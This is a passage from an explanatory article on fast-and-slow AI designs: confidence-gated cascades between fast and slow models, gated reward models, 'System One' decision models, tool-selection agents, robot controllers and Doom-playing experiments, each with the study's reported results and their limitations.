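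4. If there is time, it calls the slow solver when:

expected gain in reward ≥ cost − reflection

Suppose the slow solver needs 0.2 seconds and 1 second remains, so the cost is 0.2. If reflection is 0.1, the controller calls the slow solver only if its expected gain is at least 0.1, on a scale that makes rewards comparable with costs. The controller updates reflection between journeys by replaying some recent ones with the slow solver alone. If the slow solver would have done better, the controller raises reflection and so calls that solver more often. It also occasionally chooses a solver at random to keep learning about both.

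The table shows averages over 500 journeys in each of ten grids, with a fast solver that moved at random a quarter of the time.

| | Reward | Moves | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast solver alone | −453 | 12.2 | 1 ms |
| Slow solver alone | −208 | 11.5 | 236 ms |
| SOFAI | −122 | 9.4 | 70 ms |

SOFAI did better than the slow solver and took less than a third of the time. It also came to rely on the fast solver as it gained experience, much as practice lets people answer quickly what they once had to work out slowly. When the researchers raised the risk level from its minimum to its maximum, the slow solver's share of moves rose from 22% to 34% and broken constraints fell from 1.75 to 0.94 per journey.

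The gain in reward mostly disappeared in another of the group's experiments, which penalised three kinds of move instead of four. The slow solver alone averaged a reward of −40. With the same controller settings, SOFAI averaged between −38 and −430, depending on how randomly the fast solver moved. It beat the slow solver with only one of the five versions of the fast solver, taking 12 milliseconds per journey compared with the slow solver's 63. The evidence is therefore good that SOFAI saves time when the fast solver is competent, but mixed on whether it chooses better moves than the slow solver.

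### SOFAI with a planner, and with a reasoning model

In *Thinking Fast and Slow in Human and Machine Intelligence* (2025), Fabiano, Ganapini and colleagues applied SOFAI to planning. The fast solver was Plansformer, a language model trained to write plans, and the slow solver was one of two ordinary planners. The controller could simulate each plan to see whether it reached the goal, so it didn't have to rely on Plansformer's confidence. If the plan failed and there was time left, the controller called the planner. Each system had 60 seconds per problem, on 100 problems from each of six domains.

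| | Correct plans | Shortest possible plans | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plansformer | 71% | 68% | 2.2 s |
| Fast Downward (planner) | 76% | 76% | 17.1 s |
| SOFAI with Fast Downward | 84% | 81% | 8.7 s |
| LPG (planner) | 100% | 46% | 0.7 s |
| SOFAI with LPG | 100% | 76% | 2.4 s |

Here Fast Downward was looking for the shortest plan and often ran out of time, so adding Plansformer improved reliability by quickly solving some of the problems Fast Downward couldn't finish. LPG alone solved every problem, and faster than the combined system. Adding Plansformer to LPG made the plans shorter, because the controller kept Plansformer's plan whenever it worked. SOFAI's benefit therefore depends on what the slow solver lacks, and someone choosing between these five systems purely for correct plans would pick LPG on its own.

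A newer version uses language models for both parts. In *Language Models Coupled with Metacognition Can Outperform Reasoning Models*, Khandelwal, Rossi and colleagues (2025) used IBM's Granite 3.3 with thinking turned off as the fast model and a small version of DeepSeek R1 as the slow one. An exact program checked each answer and sent Granite feedback on its errors, for up to 15 rounds. If Granite still failed, or stopped improving, the controller passed the problem to R1.

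On graph colouring with 25 points, the combined system solved 42% of problems and R1 alone solved 2%. On a debugging test, the figures were 70% and 37% for Python, and 73% and 40% for C++. But R1 alone apparently answered without feedback from the checker, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of using two models from the benefit of exact checking. R1 solved almost no graph colouring problems by itself, so nearly all the combined system's successes there must have come from the fast model and the checker.

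Including Granite's failed attempts in the handover to R1 helped R1 fix bugs, where most of the program was already right, but made it worse at graph colouring. This may be because one wrong colour can force changes across the whole graph, which makes a failed attempt a poor place to start.

### Thresholds, errors and cost

Graph colourings and plans have exact tests. For most questions there is no such test, and a cascade has to rely on the fast model's confidence. Take a well-calibrated fast model, whose confidence matches its accuracy, and give it 1,000 questions:

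| Confidence | Questions | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 600 | 30 |
| 80% | 250 | 50 |
| 60% | 150 | 60 |

Suppose the fast model costs 0.1 cents per question, and a slow model costs 2 cents and is right 95% of the time on every kind of question. The threshold then sets both the number of errors and the bill:

| Questions passed to the slow model | Errors | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 140 | $1 |
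| Those below 70% confidence | about 88 | $4 |
| Those below 90% confidence | 50 | $9 |
| All, without using the fast model | 50 | $20 |

With a threshold of 90%, the cascade makes no more mistakes than the slow model and costs less than half as much. The fast model is no better than the slow one on the questions it doesn't pass on, so the cascade doesn't make fewer mistakes either.

The best threshold depends on what a mistake costs. If the fast model's confidence is p, the slow model's accuracy is q, a slow call costs c and a mistake costs L, passing the question on is worthwhile when:

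(q − p) × L > c

If a mistake costs 10 cents, a question is worth passing to the slow model only when the fast model's confidence is below 0.95 − 2/10 = 0.75. If a mistake costs a dollar, the threshold rises to 0.93. In practice the slow model's accuracy, q, isn't constant, because questions that are hard for the fast model are often hard for the slow one too.

A good gate requires sensitivity as well as calibration. Sensitivity is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. A model that gets 86% of the questions right and always reports 86% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to decide which answers to pass on. Its sensitivity is 0.5, no better than a coin toss, compared with 0.76 for the model in the example.

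### A judge that thinks when it is unsure

Developers train language models using reward models, which are networks that judge which of two answers people would prefer. In *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026), Wu, Zhang and colleagues at Fudan University and the Chinese company Meituan present a reward model that can judge quickly or slowly with the same weights.

The model's first token is its quick verdict, A or B. The gate computes two signals from the probabilities for that token: the gap between the two verdicts, |P(A) − P(B)|, and the total probability of tokens that aren't verdicts, which is a sign of confusion when it is high. If both signals show less confidence than the model typically has when it is right, the program adds the word "tie" to the prompt, and the model writes out its reasoning before judging again.

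| Version with 8 billion weights | Average score on three benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Always fast | 77.6 |
| Always slow | 84.2 |
| Gated | 84.3 |

The gated version was as reliable as the slow one, but used 22.5% fewer tokens and took 19 seconds per case on average instead of 26. The reduction in tokens was smallest on the hardest cases, at only 6% on JudgeBench, a set of difficult factual comparisons.

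In 1,523 of 14,632 cases, the quick answer was wrong and slow thinking would have corrected it. The gate missed only 64 of these mistakes, where the model was confidently wrong. It was less successful when slow thinking made the answer worse. On JudgeBench, the quick verdict was right and the slow one wrong in 18% of cases. Wu and colleagues calculate that always choosing the better mode would raise the JudgeBench score from 73.0% to 90.3%. That estimate is too high because there are only two possible verdicts, so one must be right whenever the modes disagree, even if both are guesses.

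### Models sold as "System One"

In 2026, several companies began offering fast models for small decisions under the name "System One". A program sends the model a description of the situation and a question with a fixed set of answers, such as a list of options, yes or no, or a score. The model returns a probability for each answer in one forward pass and writes no text. *From Retrieval to Typed Decisions* (2026) credits this format to TypeSafe AI, which sells access to a model called JEV. OpenAI offers a similar service, and Cloudflare, Perplexity and others have released models that anyone can download. According to Roitman, using a language model for such a decision can cost 40 to 400 times as much as using a specialised one.

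These companies are vendors, so their accuracy claims need outside tests. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026), a study from Carnegie Mellon University, tested 14 System One models and several language models on 19,663 situations from simulated homes, text games, customer service, web browsing and coding, asking for the next action in each. JEV chose correctly 76.3% of the time and the best System One model, Eikos-27B, 79.5%. OpenAI's reasoning model GPT-6.1 Sol scored 88.4%, but cost about 73 times as much as JEV and typically took 2.3 seconds instead of 0.2.

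The researchers also asked each model factual questions about the same situations, such as whether the last action had worked. In 73% of the cases where JEV chose a wrong action, it answered all of these questions correctly. To find out why, they generated situations in which the facts determine the right action. Some models could report every fact and could choose perfectly when given the facts, but their accuracy fell by 20 to 45 percentage points when they had to do both in a single pass. When ordinary code combined the models' factual answers, accuracy rose to between 96% and 100%.

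This is what one would expect if a forward pass can do either step but not always both. A few quick questions and an exact program were enough to fix the problem, so a slow neural network isn't the only remedy. On the simulated household tasks, facts helped much less. Giving JEV the next sub-goal raised its accuracy by 16 points, while no set of facts raised it by more than 5. Code can combine facts once someone has written the rule for combining them, but these tasks also needed a plan.

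### Choosing tools without writing text

In *System 1 agents*, Tzanis and Klontzas (2026) used the same division of labour for medical research software. Their agent has to turn a plain-English request into a call to one of 157 tools, which do things like outline organs in a scan or search a database of clinical trials. They used decision models from several outside developers without further training.

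1. The decision model chooses a tool from a list that includes "none of these". If the top two are within 0.3 of each other in probability, a follow-up question asks which of them takes the kind of values that the request mentions.
2. A yes-or-no question asks whether the chosen tool can do what the user wants. If the probability of "yes" is below 0.5, the agent declines.
3. An ordinary program reads the tool's specification and turns each setting into a multiple-choice question. The options come from the specification and from the request itself, including simple conversions such as a change of units.
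4. If the request leaves out a value that the tool needs, the agent asks the user for it.

The comparison was with nine language models running on the same computer, each tested with reasoning on and off. The table gives the best result in each group.

| | System 1 agents | Language-model agents |
|---|---|---|
| Right tool, or rightly declined | 97.0% | 95.2% |
| Stated values filled in correctly | 97.0% | 97.2% |
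| Whole request correct | 93.9% | 91.3% |
| Calls with an invented value | 0% | 5.5% |

The figure is zero because the agent can only pick from the options it is shown, so it can't make up a file name or a dosage. It can still pick the wrong option, and in a few cases it filled a missing value with another number from the request. The advantage in choosing tools was statistically significant, but the best agents of both kinds did equally well at filling in values.

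The largest gap came on 174 requests that left out a necessary value. The System 1 agents correctly reported what was missing in at least 86% of them, while no language model responded correctly to more than 6%. Much of that gap may exist because the language models weren't told to ask about missing information. The test also excluded the strongest language models, which run in the cloud, because hospitals often can't send patient data there. Turning on reasoning made five of the nine language models more accurate overall and four less accurate, so adding a slow mode wouldn't clearly have helped.

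### When a cheap gate saves little

A decision model can also handle the easy cases itself and pass only the rest to a slower model. Li (2026), in *Fast Models, Slow Evidence*, tested this with JEV and with Laya, a small model that anyone can download. JEV screened requests for safety and sent only doubtful ones to a language model for review. This cut the review bill by 23.9%, the saving Li first reported. But JEV had to process every request, and its fees came to nearly 20% of the original bill, so the true saving was 4.3%. With a more cautious threshold, the two models together cost 4.7% more than the reviewer alone. The useful gain was speed, as at least a third of requests were cleared in about 0.3 seconds instead of several.

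Another cascade let Laya answer whenever it was at least 90% confident and passed everything else to JEV. This cut JEV's fees by 45% and lowered accuracy from 76.7% to 70.7%. Laya was badly calibrated, and 26% of its answers at that confidence level were wrong. It also changed 30% of its answers when Li listed the same options in reverse order, while JEV changed 2%.

Choosing a threshold is hard because its miss rate can rise on new data. Li picked thresholds that missed 5% of important cases in one half of the data, then applied them to the other half. The miss rate there exceeded 5% about half the time, and on the smaller datasets it could reach 10 to 17%.

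*System Switch*, by the independent researcher Bailo (2026), shows how much depends on sensitivity. Bailo used 600 questions about what to do next in the shooting game Doom and counted an answer as right if it matched the choice of a simple rule-based player. Each fast model passed its least confident 30% of answers to Qwen3.6, a reasoning model that scored 69% on its own.

| Fast model | Sensitivity | Alone | With 30% passed on |
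|---|---|---|---|
| Laya, base version | 0.89 | 56% | 75% |
| Laya, decision version | 0.77 | 59% | 67% |
| Kev 9B | 0.61 | 60% | 62% |
| Strands Decider | 0.60 | 59% | 60% |

The least accurate of these four models made the best partner. Calibration was a poor guide to which model would make a good partner, since the two best calibrated of the fast models with no training on Doom had only moderate sensitivity. Base Laya's confidence was roughly informative, because it was high in fights, which Laya handled well, and low near exits, which it handled badly. Within a single kind of situation, however, its confidence did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

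The cascade scored 75% against 69% for Qwen3.6 alone, a gap small enough to be chance. The evidence that it beats passing on a random 30% of questions is stronger, though that advantage halved when the answer options appeared in random order. As with the reward model, the safest conclusion is that a good gate achieves the slow model's accuracy with a fraction of the calls.

### Running both parts at once

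A cascade keeps the user waiting whenever it calls the slow model. Google DeepMind's Talker-Reasoner, from 2024, avoids the wait by splitting a conversational agent in two. The Talker replies to the user immediately, while the Reasoner makes plans, looks things up, and writes its conclusions about the user into a shared memory. The Talker reads whatever is in the memory when it has to reply, so it may rely on conclusions that predate the user's last message.

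DeepMind's researchers tried the design as a sleep coach. An old conclusion from the Reasoner does little harm when the Talker is asking a follow-up question about someone's bedroom. It matters more when the user asks for a plan, because the Talker can produce a plausible one before the Reasoner has finished. The researchers therefore made the Talker wait at that stage, which brings back the delay where the slow part matters most. AgileThinker, another system that Bailo describes, instead lets the fast part read the slow part's unfinished reasoning.

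Robots can't wait at all, since a hand that stops to think may drop what it is holding. Several companies therefore pair a large vision-language model, which takes in camera images and an instruction, with a small network that controls the motors. The companies' own figures for how often each part runs are:

| | Large model | Motor network |
|---|---|---|
| Figure's Helix (2025) | 7–9 times a second | 200 times a second |
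| NVIDIA's GR00T N1 (2025) | 10 times a second | 120 times a second |

In Helix, the motor network acts about 25 times on each message from the large model. The message is always slightly out of date, so Figure trained the motor network with a matching delay. Google's Gemini Robotics, also from 2025, runs its large model in a data centre and a small decoder on the robot. A response takes about a quarter of a second, but it contains a series of movements, so the robot can still make 50 adjustments a second.

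The large models in Helix and GR00T N1 are slow only compared with the smaller networks they are paired with. Neither part writes out steps or does other extra computation before answering, so the two differ mainly in size and speed. They are separate because a network with billions of weights can't run 200 times a second on a robot's own computer, and a much smaller one wouldn't understand as many instructions. The update rates are evidence that the arrangement is fast enough. To show that it is also more reliable, a company would have to train a single network on the same demonstrations and compare how often each robot fails.

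### Acting on old or wrong conclusions in Doom

A robot's large model is a fraction of a second behind events, and a reasoning model can be much further behind. Better individual decisions also don't guarantee success. *Operon-S1* (2026) cites a browser agent's decision model whose agreement with its teacher rose from 19% to 75% after training, with no matching gain in completed tasks.

Bailo tested both problems by having the models play Doom, with the game running while they computed their moves. Laya's decision version chose a command every half second, usually taking about 30 milliseconds. A gate brought in Qwen3.6 if Laya's confidence was low three times in a row, or if the player seemed to be making no progress, for example by repeating one command or finding no new area for 15 seconds. Qwen3.6 received the current picture and recent history, wrote out a thought, and picked a command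 that overrode Laya's.

In the basic version, Qwen3.6 mostly issued commands to collect the nearest item, and its plans lasted about a second. Bailo then gave Qwen3.6 general advice about Doom, stopped it from choosing the commands that Laya kept repeating, and made the player follow each plan until the plan succeeded or failed, or the player ran into danger. A control version used the same gate but replaced the reasoner with a fixed command to explore. Each version played three games of three minutes.

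| Average per game | Areas visited | Doors opened | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laya alone | 77 | 5.3 | 0.7 |
| Basic reasoner | 61 | 5.0 | 0.7 |
| Improved reasoner | 83 | 8.0 | 1.3 |
| Fixed "explore" command | 83 | 9.7 | 2.7 |

The improved reasoner explored more than Laya alone, but so did the fixed command, which involved no reasoning. Most of the benefit therefore came from sticking to a decision to explore. The reasoner may have helped the player survive. With base Laya as the fast model, the player died 0.7 times per game with the reasoner and 3.7 times with the fixed command, but there were only three games per version, so the difference could be luck. The player did not reach the exit in any of the study's 33 games.

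In the versions that had the advice and stuck to their plans, the picture behind a plan was typically 9 to 29 seconds old by the time the plan took effect. In a shooting game, enemies have moved by then. Laya kept playing in the meantime, but the reasoner's plan was often for a situation that had passed.

Some plans failed because the reasoner had drawn the wrong conclusion. Across three versions of the improved reasoner, 25 plans ended at a closed door, and each time the game software suggested opening it. Qwen3.6 took the suggestion once. In 17 cases it decided that the door needed a key and sent the player to look for one, although these were ordinary doors. The advice had included the fact that some doors in Doom need keys, and the description of the scene listed a door as closed but did not include whether it was locked. Qwen3.6 could only have found out by trying the door.
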